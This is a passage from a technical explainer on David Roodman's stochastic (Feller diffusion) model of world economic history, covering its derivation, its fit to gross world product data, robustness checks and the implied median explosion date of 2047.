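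Kremer stated an error model and checked it, which was unusual in this literature, but one of the checks went badly. The Durbin-Watson statistic is near 2 when each error is unrelated to the one before. It is about 0.9 in the two weighted fits in the table, so periods of unexpectedly fast growth tend to follow one another. Kremer suggested that the relationship may have changed around 200 BCE, perhaps because earlier populations were still spreading into new land. The population estimates also change around then, from relying on archaeology to drawing on Roman and Chinese censuses.

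Roodman also objects that Kremer adds a single random error to growth in each period, whatever its length. If a plague strikes early in a decade, the smaller population grows more slowly for the rest of that decade, so the shock has a second effect through the growth equation itself. Kremer's error model therefore cannot hold for both five-year and ten-year periods, and it may understate how often extreme outcomes occur. In Roodman's simulations of histories with a known B, Kremer's method was wrong by only 0.02 on average, but its estimates were nearly three times as scattered as those from a random-process model in which shocks affect later growth. The flaw makes Kremer's estimates less precise but does not explain why they are so far above zero.

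### Why steady growth is hard to derive

Economists usually treat steady growth as the normal case and acceleration as the thing to explain. Roodman argues that theory points the other way, using a model with four inputs: technology, capital, population and human capital, which means people's skills and education. Natural resources stay fixed. Output is

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3

Because the exponents add up to 1.9, doubling all four inputs multiplies output by about 3.7. People reinvest part of output in each input, and each input wears out at a constant rate. As technology advances, reinvestment in research becomes less productive (φ is −0.5), and families raise somewhat fewer children and put more into education. Roodman chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them.

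To see why this economy cannot grow steadily, suppose that output grows 1 percent a year. Growth can remain steady only if every input keeps a steady growth rate too. Capital must then grow 1 percent, in step with the output that pays for it. By the same reasoning technology must grow 0.67 percent, population 0.93 percent and human capital 1.07 percent. But inputs that grow at these rates raise output by

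0.67 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.93 + 1.07) = 1.57 percent

This contradicts the 1 percent we started with, and any other positive rate leads to the same contradiction. The ratio of 1.57 measures the strength of the feedback. When it is above 1, growth causes faster growth, so no positive growth rate can stay constant.

Output can stand still if reinvestment exactly replaces what wears out in every input, but that balance is unstable. Roodman ran two simulations in which population started at 1. The other three inputs all started at 0.03117 in one run and at 0.03107 in the other, a difference of a third of one percent. The economy with the lower starting value fell into a poverty trap, where depreciation exceeded reinvestment. The other stayed nearly still for a long time and then exploded around 1800. Roodman chose the starting value to produce that date, so the date itself is not evidence for the model.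 The simulations show that such an economy can look stagnant for most of its history and then take off, and that a tiny difference at the start can determine whether it takes off at all. Kremer noted a similar possibility for very small societies such as Flinders Island, where people might lose technology faster than they invent it.

Robert Solow's 1956 model, the standard model of growth, avoids this instability because only capital depends on output. Technology and the labour force grow at constant rates set outside the model. If capital's exponent is 0.3 and labour's 0.7, and technology grows 0.7 percent a year and the labour force 1 percent, output growth settles at 2 percent. If capital grows faster than that for a while, diminishing returns slow it down again. This stability depends on assuming constant growth in technology and labour. Solow later warned, in a line Roodman quotes, that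 the steady state may be "a dangerous place" for growth theory to end.

### How falling fertility breaks the feedback

Solow's assumption that population growth does not respond to output is wrong for Malthusian times, but it has become more reasonable since. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, while output per person rose.

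In the fuller version of Kremer's model, the acceleration itself causes this change. Population takes time to respond to higher income and cannot grow faster than some maximum rate. As population rises, technology improves faster, until population growth can no longer keep up and income per person rises. Above some level of income, families choose to have fewer children, and population growth slows.

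If φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate n, technology growth settles at n / (1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, population growth of 1 percent gives technology growth of 2 percent, and population growth of 0.5 percent gives 1 percent. If population stops growing, technology growth falls toward zero. If φ is exactly 1, a constant population produces constant technology growth, and a growing population makes technology growth accelerate without limit. Kremer thought values below 1 were plausible. With those values, the theory that explains the past acceleration implies steady or slowing growth afterwards.

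In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999, final version 2001), Jones derived the change in fertility from people's choices. Parents divide their time between paid work and raising children. When wages are very low, a raise helps people cover necessities and afford more children. When wages are high, a further raise mainly increases the earnings parents lose by spending time on children. Fertility therefore first rises with wages and then falls.

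Jones also simulated the history of ideas from 25,000 BCE to the twentieth century. Over that time the number of new ideas per year rose by a factor of about 110,000. Population growth accounted for a factor of 108, and the help that old ideas give to new ones accounted for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 came from inventors receiving a larger share of output, which Jones links to better property rights. Without the improvements of the twentieth century, the industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later in the simulation.

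This weakens the case for a smooth law that connects growth to population size. Jones added changes in property rights partly to make the simulation match the population record, so the factor of 245 may include the effects of other causes the model leaves out. But if rewards to inventors did matter this much, a large part of the past acceleration came from a source that will run out, since inventors' share of output cannot exceed 100 percent.

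In their unified growth theory (2000), Oded Galor and David Weil try to explain Malthusian stagnation, the industrial revolution and the fall in fertility with a single mechanism. According to Roodman, education is its central link. Faster technological change makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Falling fertility therefore need not end the feedback, because better education may make up for smaller numbers.

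Roodman's four-input model can show how much this matters. The table repeats the earlier calculation, but some inputs no longer respond to output. One column uses the illustrative φ of −0.5, and the other uses −3, which Roodman derives from American data on falling research productivity.

| Inputs that respond to output | Feedback strength, φ = −0.5 | Feedback strength, φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.57 | 1.15 |
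| All except population | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Technology and capital | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Capital only, as in Solow's model | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the illustrative value, human capital keeps the economy accelerating even when population is no longer part of the feedback, but with the value from American data, removing population brings the feedback below 1. Human capital also can't replace population growth indefinitely, since a population of constant size can add to it only by learning more per person. For growth to keep accelerating, something else would probably have to replace a growing population, and AI is the usual candidate.

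### The case for taking steady growth at face value

Even if the feedback in the model were above 1, the real economy might not be unstable. In Roodman's fully endogenous model, an explosion in one input drives every other input either to infinity at the same moment or into decay. Population could therefore help output explode only by growing without limit itself, which is biologically impossible. The model lets inputs reinforce one another with no limit on how fast they can respond. Its exponents also stay the same from the Stone Age to the present, although the importance of land, schooling and organised research has changed enormously.

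Output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate for about two centuries, which also supports the case for steady growth. A theory that makes this record look like a fluke may be wrong. Many economists have tried to explain steady growth through forces within the economy, but their models usually need a parameter to take one exact value, such as a φ of 1. Jones called that choice "completely arbitrary" in 1995, and the economist Jakub Growiec later proved that, in a very broad class of models, exponential growth requires at least one such exact condition.

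Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, argues that the coincidence is unnecessary because economists have been trying to explain the wrong thing. Statistical agencies construct real GDP from yearly growth rates. They compare the goods produced in two neighbouring years at a common set of prices to get one year's growth rate, then compound these rates to get the level of GDP. A smooth exponential curve therefore shows only that the yearly rates have been steady, and the output of any particular good may have risen and then fallen.

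Suppose that goods introduced within the past year always account for 2 percent of spending, and that the total output of older goods, valued at current prices, stays level. Measured growth is then 2 divided by 98, or about 2 percent, every year. Horii shows that growth can stay positive and constant if new goods keep arriving, each good becomes cheaper relative to newer ones, and very old goods account for only a limited share of spending. This can happen with a constant number of new goods per year, a constant population, and φ equal to zero.

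Horii's model counters the claim that steady growth requires a special assumption about ideas, but it does not establish that American growth came about this way. It explains how growth can stay steady, but not how the rate rose from a small fraction of one percent to its modern level. It also does not guarantee that the present rate will last. In the example, if the newest goods' share of spending rose from 2 to 4 percent, measured growth would roughly double.

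## A random-process model of world output: how it is built

In Kremer's equation, growth depends on size, so a shock also changes later growth. The error term in his regressions ignores this effect. The omission would matter little if growth were exponential, because a shock that lowered output by a fifth would then leave it a fifth lower permanently. Roodman therefore replaced the regression with a diffusion model, in which random shocks push output off its trend at every instant.

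### How a shock feeds into later growth

In this example, an economy with a scale effect B of 1 starts with output of 100 and growth of 1 percent a year. Without shocks, its output doubles in 50 years. The table shows its output after 50 years if a single shock raises or lowers output by 20 percent on either the last day or the first.

| Shock | Output if the shock comes on the last day | Output if the shock comes on the first day |
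|---|---|---|
| 20 percent gain | 240 | 300 |
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 20 percent loss | 160 | 133 |

A gain on the first day raises the growth rate to 1.2 percent and leaves output 50 percent higher than it would have been. A loss on the first day leaves output a third lower. The effect of a shock therefore depends on when it happens, and an early gain raises output more than an early loss lowers it. A real century contains many shocks, and each changes later growth, so the error over the century is not the sum of separate errors.

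Roodman's algebraic objection to Kremer's error model starts with a rule that growth over five years equals s·y^B + δ plus a random error of fixed variance, where δ is growth or decay that does not depend on output. Applying the rule twice should give the rule for ten years. But output after five years already contains the first error, and applying the rule again raises that output to the power B, so the ten-year error takes a different form. Evenly spaced data would not fix this, because any five-year period is made up of shorter periods with the same problem.

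### The Wiener process

The solution is to let shocks arrive continuously. If we toss a coin once a year and move one step up for heads and one step down for tails, most moves cancel, and the typical distance from the start after 100 years is the square root of 100, or 10 steps. If we instead toss the coin four times a year and halve each step, the typical distance after 100 years, or 400 tosses, is 20 half-steps, the same as before. As we keep shortening the interval and the step in this way, the walk approaches a limit called the Wiener process, written W.

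The path of W has no breaks but is jagged at every magnification. The change in W over any period follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of years. Changes over separate periods are independent of one another. Since the variances of independent changes add up, the sum of two five-year changes has the same distribution as one ten-year change. The same rule can therefore apply to both the 5,000 years between the first two GWP figures and the nine years between the last two.

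Ordinary calculus was designed for smooth paths, such as the orbit of a comet. In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician Kiyosi Itô extended it to quantities subject to Wiener shocks. Roodman compares such a quantity to an apple falling towards a planet whose gravity fluctuates at random. Its exact path is unpredictable, but one can calculate how likely it is to land in any given second.

### The equation and its four parameters

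With Y for GWP, the model is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dt is a very short stretch of time, and dY and dW are the changes in output and in the Wiener process over that stretch. Dividing by Y turns the changes into growth rates:

dY/Y = (s·Y^B + δ) dt + σ·Y^(B/2) dW

The bracket is the trend growth rate, and the last term is the random shock as a fraction of output. The parameters work as follows:

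- B is the scale effect, as before.
- s is the constant that sets the general pace, also as before. In economic terms, it reflects how much of its output a society reinvests and how productive the investment is.
- δ adds growth or decay at a rate that is the same at every level of output. A negative δ is depreciation, as when tools wear out or people forget skills.
- σ sets the size of the shocks. The standard deviation of one year's shock is roughly σ·Y^(B/2), as a fraction of output.

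When s is zero, the model reduces to steady exponential growth, with a trend growth rate of δ at every level of output. Roodman tests exponential growth by fitting the equation with and without this restriction and comparing how well the two versions account for the same data.

If B is positive and δ negative, there is a tipping level of output at which reinvestment just makes up for depreciation:

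Y* = (−δ/s)^(1/B)

Without shocks, an economy that starts below this level dwindles, and one that starts above it accelerates until output becomes infinite. With shocks, either outcome is possible from any starting point, and the starting point affects only the odds. Roodman hoped this would make infinite output less paradoxical, since an explosion would be possible but not inevitable.

### Turning infinity into zero

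The equation for Y is hard to work with directly, but a change of variable makes it tractable:

X = Y^(−B)

In the growth equation without shocks or depreciation, this quantity falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero when output reaches infinity. The table shows the actual GWP series after the transformation, with B set to 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate.

| Year | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth since the row above (percent a year) | X | Fall in X per thousand years |
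|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | | 0.772 | |
| 5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.679 | 0.02 |
| 1000 BCE | 22 | 0.06 | 0.182 | 0.12 |
| 1 CE | 78 | 0.13 | 0.091 | 0.09 |
| 1000 CE | 120 | 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.02 |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.026 | 0.06 |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.5 | 0.0089 | 0.13 |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 3.9 | 0.0021 | 0.10 |

The fastest growth rate in the table is about 800 times the slowest, but the fastest fall in X is only about seven times the slowest. Accelerating growth in output thus appears as an uneven decline in X towards zero. This is partly because the fitting procedure chooses B to make the decline as regular as possible. At the 1950–2019 pace, X would fall from 0.0021 to zero in about two decades, which is why the fitted model predicts infinite output around the middle of this century.

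To find the equation for X, we need Itô's version of the chain rule. In ordinary calculus, a small change in X is the slope of the curve X = Y^(−B) multiplied by the small change in Y. But the curve bends, so an upward shock to Y lowers X by less than an equal downward shock raises it. Because the path of a Wiener process is so jagged, these differences do not vanish as the time step shrinks. They add up to an extra upward trend of half the curvature times the variance of the shocks. Three pieces result:

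- The trend in Y contributes −B·s − B·δ·X.
- The curvature contributes σ²·B·(B+1)/2, in which all powers of Y have cancelled.
- The shocks become B·σ·√X. Their sign flips, but this makes no difference because upward and downward shocks are equally likely.

Collecting the constants gives

dX = (b·X + c) dt + √(2a·X) dW

with

a = σ²·B²/2

b = −B·δ

c = −B·s + σ²·B·(B+1)/2

The mathematician William Feller analysed this process in 1951. In finance it is called the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model, published in 1985 to describe interest rates. The square root makes the shocks smaller as X approaches zero, so they cannot carry X below it. For interest rates, b is negative and c is positive, so the trend pulls the rate back towards an average. When Roodman fits the process to GWP, c is negative, and the trend carries X towards zero.

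### What happens at the boundary

The equation does not fully determine what a path does after X reaches zero, so a modeller has to add a rule. With an absorbing boundary, the path stays at zero, which for output means a permanent explosion. With a reflecting boundary, the path leaves zero at once, so output reaches infinity and immediately returns to finite values. A reflecting boundary makes little economic sense when B is positive. If B is negative, however, X and Y reach zero together, and an absorbing boundary could represent a collapse of civilisation without recovery, while a reflecting boundary could represent a collapse with recovery.

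The possible rules depend on c because the other terms in the equation vanish at X = 0. If c is negative or zero, nothing can lift the path off zero, so only absorption is plausible. If c is positive but smaller than a, a path can reach zero and either rule may apply. If c is at least as large as a, the upward push prevents a path that starts above zero from ever reaching it.

In the original parameters, with B positive, the condition c < a becomes s > σ²/2. A positive scale effect is therefore not enough for an explosion when growth is random. Shocks drag down the growth of a typical path. For example, a 20 percent loss followed by a 20 percent gain leaves output 4 percent lower. In this model, the drag rises with output exactly as fast as the scale effect does. If the shocks are large enough relative to s, the drag exceeds the scale effect at every level of output and no path reaches infinity.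 The model therefore allows for a history that accelerates without ever exploding, although Roodman's estimates are far from the range where this happens.

A family of "sticky" boundaries lies between absorption and reflection. At a sticky boundary, a path keeps returning to zero and spends some total time there, but doesn't stay for good. Peskir and Roodman (2023), in *Sticky Feller diffusions*, derive an exact formula for this case, with absorption and instant reflection as its two limits. Sticky boundaries matter only when c is between zero and a, so the fits to GWP don't involve them.

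### Fitting the model to the data

Suppose output was $120 billion in the year 1000. For any choice of s, B, δ and σ, the model implies a probability distribution for output in 1100, and we can calculate its density at the recorded figure of $164 billion. We can do the same for every pair of consecutive observations. Parameter values are better if they give higher density to the recorded outcomes.

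Maximum likelihood makes this precise. It chooses the parameter values that maximise

log L = Σ wᵢ · log p(Yᵢ | Yᵢ₋₁)

where p(Yᵢ | Yᵢ₋₁) is the density of each observation given the one before it and the number of years between them. The weights wᵢ reduce the influence of the oldest and least certain figures. Roodman's preferred series has 36 observations, which makes 35 steps. He fits the absorbing and reflecting versions separately and keeps the one with the higher likelihood.

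For most random processes, p has no exact formula, so researchers must approximate it or simulate many paths for each set of values they try. *Phenomenology of stochastic exponential growth* (2017), which describes the same estimation method, names Feller's square-root process and geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of share prices, as exceptions. *The Exponent Expansion* uses the square-root process to check an approximation method because the process's exact distribution is known and is not a normal curve.

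To write the formula for an absorbing boundary, let X₀ be the earlier value of X, X₁ the later one, and t the years between them. Define

τ = (1 − e^(−bt))/b

λ = X₀/(a·τ)

x = e^(−bt)·X₁/(a·τ)

ν = c/a − 1

When b is close to zero, τ is almost the same as t. The density of x is then

p(x) = e^(−λ−x) · (x/λ)^(ν/2) · I(2·√(λ·x))

where I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind of order −ν, a standard function that a computer can evaluate quickly. Multiplying by e^(−bt)·|B|·Y^(−B−1)/(a·τ) converts the result into a density for output.

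Added up over all finite levels of output, this density comes to less than one. The missing part is the probability that the path has already exploded:

P(explosion within t years) = 1 − G(λ)

Here G is the cumulative gamma distribution with shape parameter −ν. The missing part also affects the estimates. Because output was finite in 1820 and in 1950, parameter values that made an earlier explosion probable have a lower likelihood. The same formula gives the odds and timing of an explosion from any starting level without simulation.

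The equation for Y also has a well-defined solution, because it is linked to Feller's process, which has one. The usual theorems cannot establish this. They require that the trend not steepen without limit as output rises, and superexponential growth violates that condition.

### From the equation to a base distribution

The fitted equation can generate alternative histories that start from the same level of output as the real one but differ by chance. In one, people might invent the wheel a thousand years earlier. Roodman ran twenty such histories from the GWP of 10,000 BCE. Output exploded by 3000 BCE in one of them, and in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

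The scale effect contributes s·Y^B, or s/X, to trend growth. If X falls from X₀ to X₁, this part of the growth rate rises by a factor of X₀/X₁. Apart from the small contribution of δ, the base distribution for changes in trend growth is therefore the distribution of X₀/X₁.

How long the growth rate takes to double depends heavily on the starting level of output. At the fitted parameter values, the constant trend c lowers X by about 0.07 per thousand years, and the growth rate doubles when X halves. At the trend pace, this takes some 630 years from the output of 1 CE, where X was 0.091, but only about 60 years from the output of 1950. A base distribution for the next half-century therefore allows for much larger changes when the economy is already large.

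The upper tail is fat because equal steps in X correspond to very unequal steps in output. The table uses B = 0.55 and Roodman's estimate of s, about 0.00015, and leaves out δ.

| X | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Trend growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 80 | 0.16 |
| 0.07 | 126 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 232 | 0.29 |
| 0.03 | 587 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 4,330 | 1.5 |

Suppose the central forecast for some future date is an X of 0.05. If X turns out 0.04 higher, output is about a third of the forecast. If X turns out 0.04 lower, output is almost nineteen times the forecast, and if it turns out 0.05 lower, output is infinite. The distribution of X is not quite symmetrical, since shocks weaken as X falls, but this effect is too small to even out the two tails of the output distribution.

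With an absorbing boundary, the density of X just above zero is finite and positive, so the chance that X lies between zero and some tiny value is proportional to that value. The chance that output is finite but exceeds a very high level y is therefore proportional to y^(−B). With B at 0.55, raising the level tenfold cuts this probability by a factor of only about 3.5, whereas under a normal distribution it would become negligible. The tail is so heavy that average output is infinite even among paths that have not exploded, so the median is a more useful summary than the mean. Over a short horizon, however, the whole tail may contain very little probability.

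These calculations treat the four parameters as exact. To allow for error in estimating them, Roodman also simulates 10,000 paths, each with slightly different parameter values drawn from the range consistent with the fit, and reports percentiles of the results. The spread reflects both the randomness of history and the imprecision of the estimates, but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

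### A test on artificial histories

Roodman compared the method with ordinary regression on simulated histories in which the true scale effect was known. He set B to 0.552 and the other parameters to their estimated values. He simulated 10,000 paths, starting from a GWP of $1.6 billion and moving in steps of a tenth of a year, and stopped each path at $100 trillion or after 25,000 years. From each path he took 36 observations with the same relative spacing as the real series. For example, if a path reached $100 trillion in about half the time real history took, its last observations were five years apart instead of ten.

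He applied both methods to every artificial series. The regression used nonlinear least squares, as Kremer's did, to pick the curve with the smallest squared errors in growth rates.

| | Maximum likelihood on the diffusion | Nonlinear least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimates of B | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Average error | −0.0008 | +0.019 |
| Share of series on which the method reached an answer | 97.1 percent | 98.8 percent |

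The diffusion method is much more precise than the regression. The range within two standard deviations of the true value is about 0.45 to 0.65 for the diffusion method and about 0.28 to 0.82 for the regression. Since the spread of an estimate usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the regression would need roughly seven times as many observations to be as precise.

But the diffusion method had an advantage because the diffusion had generated the artificial histories. Roodman acknowledges that statistical theory guarantees such a result when the model is correct. He defends the comparison by arguing that the diffusion is the coherent process closest in spirit to the regression. This is a reasonable argument against the regression, but it does not show that the actual world economy follows the equation. The artificial observations were also exact, whereas the real figure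 for 1 CE may be wrong by half or more. The standard deviation of 0.05 therefore measures precision under favourable conditions.

### What the simplifications cost

The Malthusian account of why incomes stayed near subsistence depends on population and income affecting each other, which a model with output as its only variable cannot represent. When B is positive, output in such a model stays constant only at the tipping level, and a shock in either direction makes it move further from that level. The model may therefore be unable to reproduce both a very long period of near-stasis and the takeoff of recent centuries.

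Roodman accepted this drawback partly because a model with several interacting inputs is too complex to solve. Such a system also becomes simpler near an explosion, where each input follows its own one-variable growth equation and all the equations share the same exponent. The estimated B can then be used to learn about the larger system. But most of the GWP series comes from times when the economy was nowhere near an explosion.

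Another drawback comes from the shock term. Roodman gave it the form √(Y·Y^(1+B)) because any other form would lose the link to Feller's process and the exact formulas that depend on it. As a result, B determines how both trend growth and the shocks rise with output. Roodman warns that this may distort the model's estimate of how random economic history has been.

Under the fitted values, one year's shock has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percent of output in 10,000 BCE, 5 percent in 1950 and 10 percent in 2019. Yet in Roodman's own annual figures from 1950 to 2019, growth stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent. Shocks of the implied size would have pushed it outside that range in many of those years. The model therefore probably exaggerates how uncertain the near future is, in both directions, when it starts from today's output. A shock term that grew more slowly with output would fit recent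 decades better, but each trial fit would then require approximation or simulation.

The process also has no memory, so its future depends only on current output. An economy that has just lost a third of its people, but kept its tools and knowledge, has the same prospects in the model as one that grew steadily to the same size. This lack of memory also causes a problem with the annual data since 1950, in which booms and slumps tend to reverse. If output is temporarily high and then grows slowly as it returns to trend, the slow growth counts in the fit as evidence that larger economies grow more slowly, which makes the estimate of B too low. For this reason, Roodman prefers to use only one figure per decade after 1950, plus the one for 2019.

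Wider spacing removes much of the business cycle but not the longer swings. In Kremer's data, periods of unexpectedly fast growth tended to follow one another. The diffusion cannot represent this pattern either, because its shocks are independent. It can produce a century of exceptional growth like the one after 1820 only through a long run of favourable shocks.

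## What the random-process model found

Roodman's preferred fit covers GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. The estimated scale effect B is 0.55. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the futures that the fitted model generates from 2019 output. The table gives the four parameters, with output in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
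|---|---|---|
| s (general pace) | 0.000147 | 0.000058 |
| B (scale effect) | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| δ (growth or decay at every level of output) | −0.000034 | 0.000127 |
| σ (size of the shocks) | 0.00457 | 0.00092 |

In these units, s is the growth rate, about 0.015 percent, that the scale effect gives an economy producing $1 billion a year. Its standard error is large because a higher B combined with a lower s gives much the same growth at the output levels in the data. The estimate of B is fairly precise. Two standard errors on either side give a range from 0.45 to 0.65, which excludes both exponential growth (B = 0) and the hyperbolic growth (B = 1) that Von Foerster and colleagues and Kremer found for population.

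The estimate of δ implies decay of about 0.003 percent a year, but its standard error is nearly four times as large, so the true value could easily be zero. Together with s and B, the estimate implies that an economy would shrink if it produced less than $69 million a year, which is enough to support about 170,000 people at subsistence. This threshold is very imprecise, with a standard error of $425 million.

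Roodman also ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE. Half of the simulated histories explode by 1527, with a standard error of about 3,300 years, so the fact that the real economy has not yet exploded is well within the uncertainty. Recorded GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations, and Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen. But he fitted the model to this same path, so it is not surprising that the path runs near the middle. The model does worse on a harder test, predicting each figure from the one before it.

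B also gives a rough estimate of φ, which shows whether research spending becomes more or less productive as technology advances. For an economy near an explosion, with constant returns to its ordinary inputs, he derives

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

With B at 0.552, φ is about 0.2 (standard error 0.18), and the other GWP samples give values from −0.3 to 0.5. A value near zero means research spending has stayed about equally productive over the very long run, whereas American data since 1930 gave −3. The formula applies near an explosion, but most of the data come from times that were nothing like one.

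### Other samples and other series

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two begin in 10,000 BCE and two in one million BCE, and each uses either annual or decennial figures after 1950. He mildly prefers the later start because language, which let people share ideas far more quickly, arose only some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and the same parameters may not hold both before and after that.

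| Start of series | Figures after 1950 | Steps | B (standard error) | Median explosion year, from 2019 output (standard error) | Chance of never exploding, from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, from the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | One per decade | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ | 0.15 |
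| One million BCE | One per decade | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.61 |
| One million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) | 5 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 0.98 |

The spacing of the modern figures affects the results more than the starting date does. As Roodman expected, annual data lower B and delay the median explosion date by about two decades or more, because booms and slumps since 1950 tend to reverse. All four median dates still fall within this century.

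The last column varies far more. Under the annual fit from one million BCE, human society began with an output of $50 million, below a tipping level of $77 million, and had a 98 percent chance of never taking off. Roodman simulated 99 histories from that point; one exploded within a quarter of a million years and the rest never escaped decay. If the model is roughly right, he suggests, our ancestors were very lucky, and we see a takeoff because otherwise nobody would be here to study it. The other explanation is that the model is badly incomplete, which he thinks it surely is, since it leaves out the Malthusian forces that kept early populations near a balance. Depreciation decides the outcome when output is tiny but has almost no effect at today's output, so the four fits can differ widely on the distant past and still give similar dates for a future explosion.

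Roodman also fitted the model to three other series, again starting in 10,000 BCE and with one figure per decade after 1950. For world population, B is 0.558 (standard error 0.068), almost the same as for GWP and about half of Kremer's estimate for his whole series. The median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the later date to the worldwide fall in fertility.

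The fitted growth equation implies growth of 0.8 percent a year at the 1968 population and 1.2 percent at the 2019 population. Actual growth fell from 2.1 percent to about 1.1 percent between those years. The two rates were close in 2019 only because the fitted rate had risen while the actual rate fell. A date of 2175 assumes that population growth will now speed up again.

The other two series are world income per person and income per person in France. France represents the most productive economies because it was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times, and because sources such as the wage records of Chartres Cathedral give good coverage from 1280. The estimate of B is 1.70 (standard error 0.34) for the world and 0.95 (standard error 0.26) for France. Roodman thinks these high values reflect how suddenly incomes began to rise a few centuries ago.

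These fits are poor. When the model is run forward from 10,000 BCE, half of the simulated histories explode before 6600 BCE, when people had barely begun to farm. In simulations that start in 2019, the median explosion date is 2028 for world income per person and 2065 for French income per person. The published estimates imply that world income per person was growing by more than 7 percent a year in 2019, but it actually grew 1.8 percent. Roodman had warned that the model suits income per person less well, because people do not reinvest a ratio in itself. The result also confirms his worry that a model with one variable cannot produce both a very long stagnation and a sudden takeoff.

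### Constant growth and doubtful data

To test exponential growth, Roodman refitted the model with s set to zero. The loss of fit gives a test statistic of 61.7 for the preferred sample and between 39 and 63 for the other three GWP samples. If growth were exponential, the statistic would exceed 3.8 in only about one sample in twenty, so the test rejects exponential growth in all four. Exponential growth fits poorly because the average rate from 10,000 BCE to 2019, 0.09 percent a year, is much too fast for the first five thousand years and about a fortieth of the rate since 1950.

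This result rules out a single constant trend over 12,000 years but, like Kremer's regressions, leaves open a trend that stayed low until about 1700 and then jumped.

Roodman then checked whether errors in the oldest figures could explain the results. He lowered every figure in line with HYDE's uncertainty band for its date. This cut GWP in 10,000 BCE to 37 percent of its original value and left modern output almost unchanged. B fell to 0.49 and the median explosion year moved to 2050. When he raised the figures in the same way, multiplying the oldest by 2.7, B rose to 0.62 and the year moved to 2043.

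The results therefore depend little on the general level of ancient output. But both checks move all the old figures in the same direction, by an amount that shrinks smoothly towards the present. The more serious doubts concern individual figures, such as the population in 5000 BCE or 1 CE, and neither check changes one figure separately from the rest.

De Long's GWP series provides a further check because it uses different assumptions about ancient incomes and new goods. It ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own series there for comparison. His shortened series gave a B of 0.595 and a median explosion year of 2031, while De Long's gave 0.517 and 2022.

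The second of these years has already passed, though the standard errors on such dates are large. The change in Roodman's own series is more interesting. With data up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 31 years away, and with data up to 2019 it was still 28 years away, because growth in those nineteen years was slower than the earlier fit implied.

### Growth rates the model implies

The gap between the fitted curve and recent history is easiest to see in annual growth rates. The table is arithmetic from Roodman's published estimates and GWP series, and does not appear in his paper. For 2010, when output was $53,704 billion, trend growth is

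0.000147 × 53,704^0.552 − 0.000034 = 0.060

or 6.0 percent a year. The last column gives the average growth that followed, as a continuously compounded rate.

| Period | Trend growth implied at the start (percent a year) | Actual average growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1940 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1940–1950 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
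| 1960–1970 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Implied growth rises in every row because it depends only on output, which kept rising. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s. Apart from the decade of the Second World War, it exceeded the implied rate in every period before 1980 and has been below it ever since. The fit is a compromise between that century of faster growth and the four decades of slower growth that followed.

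At 2019's level of output, the model implies trend growth of 7.1 percent a year, while the economy grew 2.9 percent. One such year is consistent with the model, because a single year's shock at that level has a standard deviation of about 10 percent of output. But the difference between 7 percent and 3 percent growth has a large effect on the predicted date of the explosion.

### How the model arrives at 2047

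The calculation, again from the published estimates, uses the transformed variable X = Y^(−B), which reaches zero when output becomes infinite. For 2019,

X = 73,640^(−0.552) = 0.00206

Without shocks, X falls each year by

B·s = 0.552 × 0.000147 = 0.0000811

The tiny depreciation term makes almost no difference. At this pace X reaches zero in about 25 years, in 2044. Shocks slow the decline, because of the curvature term in Itô's chain rule:

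σ²·B·(B+1)/2 = 0.0000089

The net fall is then 0.0000722 a year, and X reaches zero after a little more than 28 years, in 2047.

If we ignore depreciation and hold the parameters at their estimated values, 90 percent of the model's paths explode between 2039 and 2059. The waiting time is X/a divided by a random number from a gamma distribution with shape parameter 23.8, where a is σ²·B²/2. For 2019, X/a is about 647, and the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the gamma distribution are 16.4, 23.4 and 32.3, which gives waits of about 40, 28 and 20 years.

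The range from 2039 to 2059 shows how much chance events could move the explosion if the parameters were exactly right. Roodman's 95 percent range, 16 years on either side of 2047, shows how far off the median could be because the parameters are uncertain. A prediction that assumes the model is correct would have to include both kinds of uncertainty, so its range would be wider than either.

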